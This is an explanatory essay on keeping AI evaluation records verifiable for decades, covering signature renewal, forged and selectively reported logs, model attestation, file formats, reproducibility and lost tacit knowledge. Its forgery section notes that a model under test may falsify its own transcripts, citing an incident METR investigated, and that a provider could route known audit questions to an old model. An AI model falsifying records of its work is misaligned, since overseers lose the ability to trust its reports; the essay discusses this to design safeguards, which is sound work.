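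An attacker may not need to factor an RSA key to forge its signatures. Researchers forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without learning the private key, using 1,380 core-years of ordinary computing. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) quotes a description of the result as cutting RSA's security to "an unacceptably low threshold". Schneier's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* gives a calmer account. The underlying idea dates from 2007, and the attack works only on signatures without padding, the formatting that signing software normally adds. An auditor checking an old 1,024-bit signature would want to know whether it was padded.

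A long key doesn't protect against bad software. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) deals with keys whose prime factors are not random enough. A computer stores a large number in blocks, much as people write one in digits, and in the faulty keys the blocks of both primes hold unusually small values. Multiplying the primes then works like multiplying two polynomials, with nothing carried from one block to the next. Polynomials are easy to factor, so an attacker can factor the product polynomial and recover the primes from its factors. The attack doesn't work on properly generated keys, because the blocks of their primes typically hold full-sized values.

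### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

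Neither statement names the affected methods. Soghoian (2026) collects the public clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that there may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, the main alternative to RSA for signatures. Bruce Schneier has heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, is "broken", a term cryptographers also use for weaknesses that fall far short of a practical attack. No official has confirmed either account.

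The two companies are withholding exactly when they made their discoveries, which is the most awkward detail for an archive. An old signature is good evidence if an auditor can show that it existed before anyone could forge it, but the auditor can't show this when the date of the first possible forgery is secret. The companies place their own discoveries "in recent months", but someone else may have found the same weaknesses earlier and kept quiet. A cautious auditor in 2046 may give little weight to an elliptic-curve signature from 2026 with no other evidence to support it.

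Official deadlines for replacing the older methods are also changing. In October, NIST published its plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Cryptographers designed post-quantum methods to withstand future quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic curves outright. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan deprecates both at every approved key size after 2030. On 3 December, however, NIST promised a faster timetable. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a presidential order already requires post-quantum signatures on high-value government systems by 2031, and that the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet. When a developer upgrades its systems, the signatures already in its archive don't change, so someone has to update them separately.

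### Renewing the evidence

Old encrypted files are beyond rescue once an attacker has copied them and the encryption fails. Old signatures can be saved, if the archive acts in time. *MoPS* (2017), a design for long-term storage, gives every signature, key and hash a validity period. Before the period ends, the archive obtains a fresh attestation that covers the previous one. The internet standard RFC 4998 defines a format for the resulting chain, called an evidence record. For the 41 percent evaluation, the chain might look like this:

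1. In 2026 the developer signs the top of its hash tree with RSA, and an authority timestamps the signature.
2. In 2029, while forging that timestamp is still infeasible, the archive obtains a second one, which uses a post-quantum signature and covers the first.
3. In 2041 cryptographers begin to doubt the hash function. The archive hashes every original file again with a newer function, together with all the earlier evidence, and obtains a third timestamp.

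The auditor in 2046 checks the timestamps from newest to oldest. The third is still secure, so it shows that the files and the second timestamp existed in 2041, when nobody could forge the second. The second shows that the first existed in 2029, and the same reasoning links the first to the developer's signature. If the archive had carried out step 2 five years late, the chain would show only that the evidence existed in 2034, when somebody might already have been able to forge it.

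The renewal in step 3 takes far more work than the one in step 2, because the archive has to read every file it holds, including all 80 TB of any training text. In step 2 it sends only one small hash, and the new timestamp can cover a million files. The archive also needs to save the certificates that link each key to a name, since the authorities that issued them may close, as E-Certify did.

One option for the new signature method is ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum standard that relies on structured lattices. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems of this type. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found no practical threat. Breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. But the group expects the attack to improve. It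 recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and building systems whose parts are easy to replace.

Two signatures that rely on the same mathematics can fail together, just as two copies in one account can. An archive could pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose security depends only on hash functions, which the archive has to trust anyway. SLH-DSA signatures are large for web traffic but very small compared with a 10-megabyte transcript.

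Publishing the hash widely is a useful fallback because it involves no keys. If a hundred libraries hold the newspaper that printed the hash, a forger would have to alter every copy. A developer worried about the undisclosed weaknesses could do this now for everything it has already signed.

### Forged, selected and untrue records

A complete evidence record shows that a file existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but someone could have put false information in it before then.

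Until recently, a record's size gave some protection against forgery. A forger would have needed months to invent 2,000 long transcripts with consistent settings, believable error messages and the usual dull mistakes. A language model can now produce them with little effort, so an auditor should give much less weight to whether a file looks right and more to evidence from outside it. A timestamp from 2026, for example, rules out a forgery made in 2040, but the file could still have been forged before it was timestamped.

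Easy forgery also helps people who want to deny genuine records. If an employee leaks an embarrassing transcript, the developer can call it AI-generated, and outsiders may have no way to tell. But if the developer had already published the top hash of a hash tree that includes the transcript, and the employee also leaks the few hashes that connect the two, outsiders can confirm that the transcript was in the developer's records. Developers have to accept this risk if they want to use published hashes to make their good results believable.

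The model under test may also falsify records, as in the OpenAI incident that METR investigated. If software computes the hash only at the end of a run, the hash will match the falsified version. The logging software should hash each message as it arrives, on a machine that the model can't access.

Selective reporting is harder to prevent. A developer could run a test five times, timestamp all five results, and show the auditor only the most convenient one. Registering each run in an append-only log before it starts would help. If the log lists 2,400 runs and the archive holds 2,000 transcripts, the auditor can ask about the other 400. The developer could still leave runs out of the log, but the auditor could check it independently against bills for computing time. A company that paid for twice the computing its logged runs needed should be able to explain the difference.

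### Which model gave the answer

All these methods require someone to hold the file, but a customer or regulator who uses a model over the internet does not have the model file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an investigator can keep a disk and examine it again, whereas a provider can change or withdraw its model at any time. They propose model version attestation, which would link each answer to everything that produced it.

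A provider could publish the hash of a model's weights at release and then sign every answer together with that hash. This would take little work, and it would stop the provider from later changing its claim about which model produced an answer. But the signature would show only what the provider claimed at the time. A provider that quietly switched to a smaller model to save money could keep signing its answers together with the old hash.

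Special hardware could narrow the gap. Some chips can measure the software loaded on them and sign the measurement with a key that the server's owner can't extract. The auditor would then rely on the chip's manufacturer, whose signatures become less trustworthy with age, as all digital signatures do. The provider would also have to show that a particular request went to the measured machine and not to a different one. Verifying the weights isn't enough either, since a changed system prompt can alter the behaviour of an identical model.

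The other approach is for a regulator to test from outside, by asking a fixed set of questions every week, saving the answers, and looking for changes. This works well for large changes, and Ku and Siddiqui's 50 cases would have exposed the replacement model immediately. Small changes are harder to detect. If an update raised the rate of changed answers from the usual two in 300 to three in 300, the regulator would need roughly 4,000 questions for an 80 percent chance of noticing. A provider that recognised the questions could also hide a change by sending them to the old model.

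Outsiders also have to test a model while the provider still serves it. An auditor in 2046 can compare answers from before and after a suspected change only if somebody asked the same questions both times and saved the answers. A regulator could start collecting answers now without the provider's help, paying only for ordinary access to the model.

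## Keeping formats readable and models runnable

An evidence record can show an auditor in 2046 that a file has not changed since 2026, but the auditor also needs a program that opens it. Archives have two main ways to keep files readable. Migration converts the file to a newer format that current software can read. Emulation leaves the file unchanged and imitates the old computer so that the old software still runs.

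If a developer keeps its transcripts in a commercial database, an archive could preserve them through migration or emulation. With migration, the archive would export the tables to a newer format every decade or so, check that no rows were missing, and keep the original beside the copy. Each conversion can lose information. For example, the database may record the score of a crashed attempt as "no value", and a careless export can turn that into a zero, which looks like a failure. With emulation, the archive would save the database program and its operating system along with the file. This avoids conversion errors, but the auditor then has to learn a program from 2026, and the archive needs a licence to keep running it and someone to maintain the emulator.

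### How quickly formats become obsolete

In 1995 Jeff Rothenberg, a computer scientist at the research institute RAND, compared the two methods in *Scientific American* and preferred emulation. He expected new formats to keep displacing old ones without staying compatible with them. In an expanded version of the article, *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* (1999), he asked whether the current generation of digital documents was doomed. In *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*, he repeated a joke from 1997 that digital documents last "forever-or five years, whichever comes first."

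Archivists took the warning seriously but mostly rejected the remedy. David Rosenthal, an engineer at Stanford University's LOCKSS preservation programme, noted that almost all the preservation systems that went into service afterwards planned on migration (Rosenthal, 2013). He thought the warning itself was mistaken. He argued in *Format obsolescence* that obsolescence is rare and affects rarely used formats, so archives waste money by preparing to convert everything.

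Rosenthal challenged colleagues to name a widely used format created after 1995 that had since become obsolete. According to *Is obsolescence overrated?* (Jackson, 2010), nobody had done so by the end of 2010. In *The Half-Life of Digital Formats*, Rosenthal (2010) recounts asking the audience at a preservation conference that year whether anyone had ever been forced to migrate a widely used format to keep it legible, and no one had.

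The explanation is economic. If a popular program stops opening old files, its makers annoy many users and gain little. Rosenthal (2009) gave the example of the Unix file system, which in 30 years had adapted to disks a million times larger and could still read every disk it had ever written.

A show of hands at a conference is weak evidence, and in 2010 the formats in question were at most fifteen years old. Adobe's Flash, which once ran a large share of the web's animations and games, was a later counterexample, and Rosenthal (2020) accepted that it was becoming obsolete. But the Internet Archive had already made its Flash collection playable again through an emulator. Rothenberg's five-year figure looks badly wrong for common formats, though emulation, the remedy Rothenberg preferred, has worked for Flash and for the Domesday discs.

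One part of Rosenthal's case doesn't apply to safety records. As Rusbridge summarised it, important material is now online, where it no longer depends on any particular disk or tape. But most evaluation transcripts are on a developer's private servers, often in a layout its own engineers designed. A good first question about any format for AI records is how many people outside the developer depend on it.

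### Which AI files are at risk

| Item | Risk by 2046 | Reason | What to save now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in plain text, JSON or YAML | Low | Countless programs read them, and so can a person | An explanation of every field |
| Database in one vendor's format | Moderate to high | It needs the matching program, and often a licence | An export to plain tables, with definitions of the columns and the links between tables |
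| Weights in safetensors | Low | The layout is simple and very common | The tokenizer and the code that runs the model |
| Weights in pickle | High | Loading may call code that has since moved or disappeared | An exact copy in safetensors |
| Model in ONNX | Moderate | The reader must support every operation in the file | The specification for that version |
| Model compiled for one chip | Very high | It is useless on most other hardware | The weights from which the developer compiled it |
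| Container | Moderate | It borrows part of the host computer's system | The complete image, not only the recipe |
| Software libraries | Moderate if open, high if closed | Old versions vanish from download sites | Installation files and, where possible, source code |
| Accelerator chips | Very high | They wear out, and makers stop supporting them | Reference answers from the original hardware |

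JSON and YAML store structured data as ordinary text, so an auditor could open a JSON file in a text editor and work out most of it even if every JSON program disappeared. YAML is common for settings files, and any valid JSON file is also valid YAML (Murray, Caringola and colleagues, 2025, *File Format Flair for the Holidays!*).

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on different computers. Developers often keep only the instructions for building one. Instructions that install "the latest PyTorch" will build a different container after PyTorch's next release, and instructions that fetch an exact version will fail once the site hosting it closes. Even a complete container does not include the core of the operating system or the driver that controls the AI chip, so an archive has to save those separately or expect to adapt the program later.

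The chips are the item most likely to disappear, but the model could still run without them, because an ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic more slowly. The trillion-weight model from the storage example takes up 2 terabytes. A server that reads its memory at 400 gigabytes a second would need five seconds to read all the weights once, which it may have to do for every token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. A 1,000-token answer would then take about 83 minutes. That is far too slow for repeating 2,000 long transcripts but fast enough for checking some short answers, and computers in 2046 will presumably be faster.

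### Formats for weights

Safetensors is the default format on Hugging Face, the main site where people share models. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file consists of a JSON header of up to 100 megabytes that describes the tables of weights, followed by the raw numbers. If the header describes a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns in bfloat16, which uses two bytes per number, the table must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so a reader can check whether the header and the data agree. A programmer in 2046 who had never seen the format could probably write software in an afternoon to read it.

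Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, is much riskier. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call functions in other software. The file identifies each function by its full path, as a comment in PyTorch's source code explains. If a developer reorganises its code in 2029 and the path changes, a file from 2026 may no longer load. The ability to call functions also lets an attacker hide malicious instructions in a model file, which is why Hugging Face created safetensors.

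According to PyTorch's documentation, users can reduce the problem by saving only a "state dict", which contains a model's learned numbers and the other stored values it needs. The file then depends on less outside code, but it doesn't contain the code that runs the model.

Archives should convert pickle files to safetensors while the original software still works. Unlike most migrations, this one can be lossless. Weights are only numbers, so a program can compare each one before and after the conversion to confirm that none has changed.

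Sirazitdinova and Nardini, in *Choosing the right format for your AI model*, recommend ONNX for moving a model between software frameworks and TensorRT for speed on NVIDIA's chips. An ONNX file describes the calculations as well as the weights, so the archive doesn't have to rely on separate model code. TensorRT compiles a model for particular hardware, so the compiled file should never be the only copy, but it is worth keeping as evidence of what a provider ran.

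GGUF, a format for running language models on home computers, stores the weights and the tokenizer's data in a single file, which would suit an archive well. But people usually round the weights to fewer bits when they make a GGUF file. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model may behave differently from the original, so testing the copy in 2046 would not establish what the original could do.

### What the format registries cover

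Archivists identify unlabelled files with software that compares the first bytes of each file with a registry of known formats. PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* (2026), an entry in the UK National Archives' registry, gives the format's signature as the letters "GGUF" followed by a version number. Safetensors files start with the length of their header, which differs from file to file, so they are harder to recognise.

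The registries have only begun to cover weights. The Library of Congress has described PyTorch's format (Murray, Caringola and colleagues, *New File Format Research and Documentation on the Sustainability of Digital Formats*). None of the formats it added in the second half of 2025 was a weight format, though it planned to work on AI formats in 2026. PRONOM added three versions of GGUF in June 2026 (*Release V123*, 2026) and NumPy, a general format for tables of numbers, in September (*Release V125*, 2026). Neither release added safetensors, pickle or ONNX.

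The US National Archives (NARA) is further behind. NARA's *Digital Preservation Framework Updates, April* (2025) put its total at 759 formats, and none of the nine newest was for model weights. NARA's *Digital Preservation Framework* has record categories ranging from digital audio to navigational charts, but none for AI models. The one format NARA added in late 2025, though useful, was not for weights either. It was the timestamp reply, the file that a time-stamping authority sends back (*Digital Preservation Framework Updates, October*, 2026). NARA plans to keep these files as they are and is still asking how they end up in social media archives.

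A registry entry doesn't mean that an archive will accept the format, as the Library of Congress's *Format Descriptions* states. The Library's *Recommended Formats Statement* mainly covers published works, has no section on AI models, and rules out encrypted files. A developer that keeps its model weights secret would probably insist on encryption, so it would need a different archive or a separate agreement.

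Until the registries catch up, a developer can apply the seven tests in the Library of Congress's *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. They cover whether the specification is public, how widely the format is used, whether a person can inspect files with simple tools, whether files describe their own contents, what else the files depend on, whether patents restrict their use, and whether technical locks do. Safetensors does well on nearly all of these but is weak on self-description, because the header gives the name and shape of each table but not what the model does with it.

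Format registries can also close. One at Harvard was active only from 2005 to about 2010, according to the Library of Congress's *Formats, Evaluation Factors, and Relationships*. The systems behind PRONOM, the UK National Archives' registry, are nearly 25 years old and hard to maintain, according to the Digital Preservation Coalition's *Explore the new PRONOM beta and share your feedback*, and the Archives is replacing them. A format's specification takes up almost no space, so a developer might as well put it in the same package as the weights, along with the source code of a program that reads the weights.

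### Why the same weights can give different answers

Rerunning a model requires its tokenizer and its template as well as its weights. The tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number, which the model takes as input. If the archive lost the tokenizer and someone substituted another, token 4,217 might mean "river" where the model had learned "invoice", and the output would be nonsense. The template is the text pattern that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A slightly wrong template is harder to notice because it may only make the model a little worse, and an auditor might then conclude that the developer had exaggerated the model's score.

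Many evaluations also relied on outside services. The scaffold may have sent searches to a commercial search engine, or another company's model may have graded the answers. Saving the scaffold's code does not preserve these services, so the developer should record every reply they return during the test. A later reviewer can replay those replies when rerunning the test, but only until the model sends a request that was not made in the original run.

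Suppose the archive has saved everything. The answers may still differ, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Around 256, bfloat16 can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the computer rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same result. Adding the two 1s first gives a different total:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

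AI chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so the real discrepancies are far smaller. But a model does billions of additions for each token, and different chips split them up differently. Serving software also changes the split according to the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy, even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always chooses its highest-scoring token.

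A tiny discrepancy matters when two tokens have almost the same score, because it can make the model pick the other one. Everything the model writes afterwards then continues from different text. If this happened once in 10,000 tokens on average, about 10 percent of 1,000-token answers would come out differently, as would more than 99 percent of 50,000-token agent runs.

Developers can use software that always adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though it runs slower. This allows exact repeats on the same type of chip, but a rerun in 2046 will almost certainly use another type. An auditor who finds that a transcript does not repeat word for word will therefore learn very little without knowing how large a difference to expect from an honest rerun.

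### Reference answers, as in aircraft design

Aerospace engineers already have a way of setting that limit. An aircraft may fly for decades after the software used to design it has disappeared, and its manufacturer must still be able to open the designs. European and American manufacturers therefore developed LOTAR (Long Term Archiving and Retrieval), a family of standards for preserving digital designs.

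LOTAR's main safeguard is a set of validation properties. Before archiving a bracket's design, the manufacturer uses the original program to calculate properties such as its volume, surface area and centre of gravity. The manufacturer then converts the design to an open format and archives it with those values. Years later, a new program opens the design, recalculates the values and compares them with the archived ones. If the volume has grown by 3 percent, the conversion may have filled in a hole. If the volume is right but the centre of gravity has shifted, the hole may be in the wrong place. Design programs handle curves slightly differently, so the comparison allows differences up to a stated tolerance.

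The equivalent for a model is a set of fixed inputs, the outputs it gave in 2026, and a tolerance for each output. Giving the model the original answer and recording its scores for the most likely next tokens at each position works better than comparing full answers. When the model generates its own answer, a small difference in scores can change its choice between two nearly tied tokens, and with it the rest of the text. Supplying the original answer prevents this. Saving 20 scores at each of 100,000 positions, at eight bytes per score, takes only 16 megabytes.

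The developer should store each input both as text and as token numbers. If an auditor's tokenizer turns the text into different numbers, the fault is in the tokenizer. If the numbers match but the scores don't, the auditor should suspect the weights or the code that runs them.

Before archiving the model, the developer can set the tolerance by running the inputs on two or three types of chip and with several batch sizes. If the scores never differ by more than 0.02, a tolerance of 0.05 leaves some room for unfamiliar hardware. The choice is partly a guess, because the developer can't test on the chips that will be in use in 2046. But a missing component would probably cause differences many times larger, so the exact figure shouldn't matter much.

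A second check compares the whole system's success rates before and after rebuilding. In the 41 percent example, the success rate from rerunning the same 200 tasks ten times each had a standard error of about 0.6 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of √2 × 0.6, or about 0.85 points, so a complete rebuild should score between about 39.3 and 42.7 percent 19 times out of 20. A result of 36 percent would suggest that the rebuilt system was missing something.

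### Collecting evidence before a model is retired

Only someone who holds the weights can preserve a model in this way. Everyone else has to collect evidence before the provider retires the model. A few developers, including Anthropic, have promised to keep their weights, but that alone does not let outsiders run the models.

AI models are retired quickly. Ku and Siddiqui found a median model life of 16.45 months across 22 retirements by three providers. Seventeen models lasted less than two years, and the shortest life was 3.9 months. These figures are counted from the published release date, so they don't measure how long a model was available on any particular service. For example, Anthropic stopped serving Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own platforms on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud had a later shutdown date for it. An auditor who needs an old model should check every company that sells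 access to it.

The replacement that Groq recommended reversed 19 of the older model's 50 decisions, or 38 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 26 to 52 percent). Eighteen of the 19 changed from approval to refusal. The older model approved 23 of the 50 cases and the replacement approved only six, so a customer who switched would have become much stricter without deciding to.

The two models ran under very different settings. The older model had a limit of 120 tokens and no reasoning setting, while its replacement had a limit of 900 tokens and low reasoning effort. Ku also paired the two models after Siddiqui had collected the answers for another purpose. On a second path that Groq recommended, the replacement reversed 32 of 50 decisions, but the older model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so the comparison was a poor test. The weights of all four models are public, so anyone could repeat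 the comparisons with matching settings.

The models' explanations were less stable than their decisions, which rarely changed when Siddiqui repeated a case. Over three runs at temperature zero, the wording of the reasons varied in 40 of 100 model-case pairs for the Llama models and 24 of 100 for the GPT-OSS models. Different wording can carry the same meaning, so this doesn't show that the reasons themselves changed. Ku and Siddiqui still advise keeping an explanation only as a record of what the model wrote, unless separate tests show that the model's explanations are stable.

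Their remedy is the Verification-Time Preservation Package, evidence that an organisation gathers while the model is still available. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the applicant may later claim that the refusal depended on their postcode. The bank would do the following.

1. When it makes the decision, it saves the model's exact version and host, the instructions, the settings, the lending policy, the evidence and the outcome, with hashes and signatures. If it wants to describe the evidence as independently verified, someone outside its control has to check the package and sign it.
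2. It repeats the same request to measure how often the model contradicts itself. Thirty identical decisions leave room for a true rate of change of up to about 11 percent. Getting that limit below 2.4 percent takes 157 identical decisions in a row, assuming that the repeats are independent.
3. It writes down a test of the postcode question, including how large an effect would matter, before it sees any results. Then it sends pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode and saves every answer.
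4. It records whether anyone can still run the model, and which questions it left untested.

Step 3 might involve 200 pairs. In 18 of them, changing the postcode turns a refusal into an approval, and in two it does the reverse. The approval rate rises by (18 − 2) / 200, or 8 percentage points. The standard error for paired results like these is

√(18 + 2 − (18 − 2)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.022

which gives a 95 percent interval from 3.8 to 12.2 points. Ku and Siddiqui accept a finding only if the whole interval lies above the smallest effect that the bank had said would matter. If the bank had chosen 2 points, the finding stands. If it had chosen 5, the result is inconclusive, which does not mean that the postcode had no effect. The bank has an obvious interest in choosing a high number, so a regulator should set it.

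The package has no answers to questions that nobody thought of in time. If the applicant's lawyer asks in 2046 about a first name instead of a postcode, and nobody can run the model, the bank can only say that it doesn't know. Ku and Siddiqui want organisations to admit this and not test a replacement model as if it were the original.

### Whether a repository can hold an AI system

William Kilbride, who gave the Digital Preservation Coalition talk in 2023, doubts that archives are the right kind of institution for AI. An OAIS archive needs a finished object to look after. Kilbride compares AI with search engines, whose companies keep changing their ranking systems and adjust the results to each user, so a search engine has already changed by the time an archivist has worked out how to preserve it. Twenty years after search became central to computing, outsiders still can't see how the rankings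 work, and Kilbride expects AI to be worse.

Kilbride thinks even a small, self-contained system would fit OAIS only if archivists knew exactly what they had to reproduce and that requirement never changed. Otherwise, people may end up asking a newer AI to answer in the style of GPT-4. They would then have to understand both the old system and how the new one misrepresents it.

Some of this is now out of date. Kilbride's example of secrecy was OpenAI's report on GPT-4, but OpenAI published the weights of two other models in August 2025. The larger model has about 120 billion weights, which take up at most 240 gigabytes at two bytes each. The published weights are a finished object that an archive can receive and look after. Reference answers with tolerances would define exactly what a rerun of the model has to reproduce.

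The objection still holds for products. A chatbot that searches the web, remembers its users and sends each question to one of several models is far more like a search engine than a file. No archive could store all of it, and a copy of one model's weights would not show what a particular customer saw. For such a product, an archive can keep the transcripts and a dated record of which components were in use, and it should state clearly that nobody will be able to run the product again.

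Ku and Siddiqui's approach partly avoids the problem by matching the evidence to the claim. An auditor needs only an intact record to show that a bank refused a loan on a certain day. To show which policy and documents the decision relied on, the auditor needs those as well. Only a claim about what the model would have done with a different input requires a running model or tests run in advance. An archive that can't preserve the system can still support the first two kinds of claim, which probably cover most of what a court or regulator will ask.

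### Reviving old formats with coding agents

AI coding agents are suited to the kind of guesswork used in the sixteen-month Domesday rescue. They can propose a structure for an unknown file, write a program to read it, see where the program fails and try again hundreds of times. For the RSA-896 record, Claude adapted software to graphics chips, and an archive would need similar work if it had a model's code but none of the original hardware.

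That is indirect evidence, since the factoring software was open and anyone can check the answer by multiplying two numbers. An old database has no such check. An agent told to make a file readable may write a program that looks right but skips damaged rows or turns missing scores into zeros. The archive can guard against this by storing simple totals with the file, as LOTAR does with volumes. If the intrusion test's record lists 1,000 transcripts and 31 successes, a program that finds only 994 transcripts is wrong, even if it also finds all 31 successes.

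Agents could make it cheaper for archives to revive old databases on request than to convert them all in advance. Suppose an archive holds 500 databases in declining formats, converting each one now costs $500, and auditors will eventually ask for ten of them. Converting everything costs $250,000, so waiting and reviving only those ten is cheaper if each revival costs less than $25,000. Waiting would be a mistake if each revival took a programmer sixteen months, but it is clearly better if an agent and a supervising engineer can do it in a week. Waiting also avoids the errors that repeated conversions introduce.

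How much an archive saves depends on what it kept. An AI agent can rewrite an obsolete library from its source code and can often work out the layout of an undocumented file, but it can't recover a lost decryption key, a closed grading service or the meaning of an unexplained score. Because revival is cheap, archives have good reason to spend less on routine conversion and to put some of the savings into reference answers and written explanations while the engineers who ran the tests are still there to provide them.

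## Knowledge that was never written down

Engineers can't write down everything they know, even with plenty of time. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). For example, a tester who has read thousands of transcripts may sense that a model gave up on a task too early but be unable to list the signs.

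### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material inside the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The government keeps the material's composition secret, but outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s and later dismantled the production line, keeping only a small pilot plant for test batches.

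In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost everyone with expertise in making it had retired or left.

NNSA had listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and planned to open a new factory early enough to leave two years for practice. Meanwhile, it would experiment in the pilot plant and look into a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. The pilot plant lost its funding to other warhead programmes in 2003 and never did all the planned work. NNSA shelved the substitute at the start, partly because it had made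 Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had described that assumption as often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches were faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, which NNSA had revived, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby. (The figure of $92 million that circulates online counts the substitute twice.)

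Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, explained the fault in its weapons journal in 2009. As The War Zone recounts, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new Fogbank was purer than the old, which had contained an impurity the warhead needed. In the 1980s some of that impurity had survived the cleaning stage and slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. The original makers had not documented or controlled the impurity because they didn't know it mattered. Once the new team understood this, they added it back in a measured amount.

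In a 2009 statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe. It blamed the usual difficulties of starting a complex factory from scratch, made worse by the retirements. This can be reconciled with the Los Alamos account, because some kind of recipe did survive, but it left out something that no reader could have known was missing.

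GAO put much of the blame on management, and noted that the factory's delay was almost exactly as long as the programme's. It later closed its recommendation for more realistic schedules as not implemented, and found the same problem in later warhead programmes. So Fogbank doesn't show that lost knowledge alone caused the year's delay and the $69 million in extra costs. But if the factory had opened on time, it would probably have made the same over-purified material, and NNSA would just have had longer to work out why.

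Interviewing Fogbank's retired experts would not have revealed the role of the impurity, because they were unaware of it. A thorough chemical analysis of a stored sample of the old material might have revealed it.

The result of an AI evaluation can also depend on conditions the testers never noticed. Suppose the practice network in an intrusion test was slow, so the model's elaborate commands timed out and it fell back on simple ones that happened to work. If the test were rebuilt on faster machines, the model might score lower, and none of the original testers could say why. An auditor with timestamped transcripts might notice the timeouts.

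Good records can still preserve a lot of know-how. Workers at Rocky Flats, a now-closed Colorado plant, made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail. Weapons makers still rely on that documentation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026). The writer runs the laboratory's data division and is hardly neutral, but the contrast with Fogbank's few records is clear.

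### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have drawings and equations, but building them would in some ways be like inventing them again.

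MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. But the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Later programmes began with much more written knowledge and were not obviously quicker. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test their copy until 1949.

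Weapons design still takes a long time to learn. In *Transforming learning*, Gibson (2026) interviews a Los Alamos physicist who estimates that newcomers need five to ten years to become truly productive.

The historical evidence is hard to interpret because know-how was never the only thing in short supply. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a country needs, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money and a test site. The Soviet programme spent much of those four years finding uranium and producing plutonium, so we can infer little from its length about how hard the design was to copy. The concept is also so loose that almost any failure to copy something can be attributed to missing tacit knowledge after the fact.

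Reinventing something is also easier than inventing it, because the second team knows it can be done and has better instruments. The Fogbank team had an incomplete recipe but got production working about two years after the new factory opened.

A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of several changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse, along with the unravelling of materials and institutions. That seems about right, because lost know-how makes rearmament slower and more expensive but not impossible.

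An AI archive has an easier task than a weapons laboratory. The auditor in 2046 wants to understand and check an old evaluation, which takes less skill than designing one, and far more of the work already exists as code and text. The main thing missing from the files is the testers' judgement.

### What AI testers know and rarely record

Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, depends heavily on the tester. Suppose the tester in the 41 percent example noticed that the model abandoned tasks after one failed login, and raised the score from 33 to 41 percent by adding an instruction to try at least three approaches. The log would contain the new instruction but not the tester's habit of checking whether the model stops too early. If that tester had left a month earlier, the developer might have reported 33 percent with equally complete logs, and no auditor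 could have told from the files that the score was too low.

The developer can't archive the tester's skill, but it can record who did the tuning, how many hours they spent and how the score changed. If four equal rounds of work gave 33, 38, 40 and 41 percent, more tuning would probably have added little, but if they gave 33, 35, 38 and 41 percent, the score was still rising when the tester stopped.

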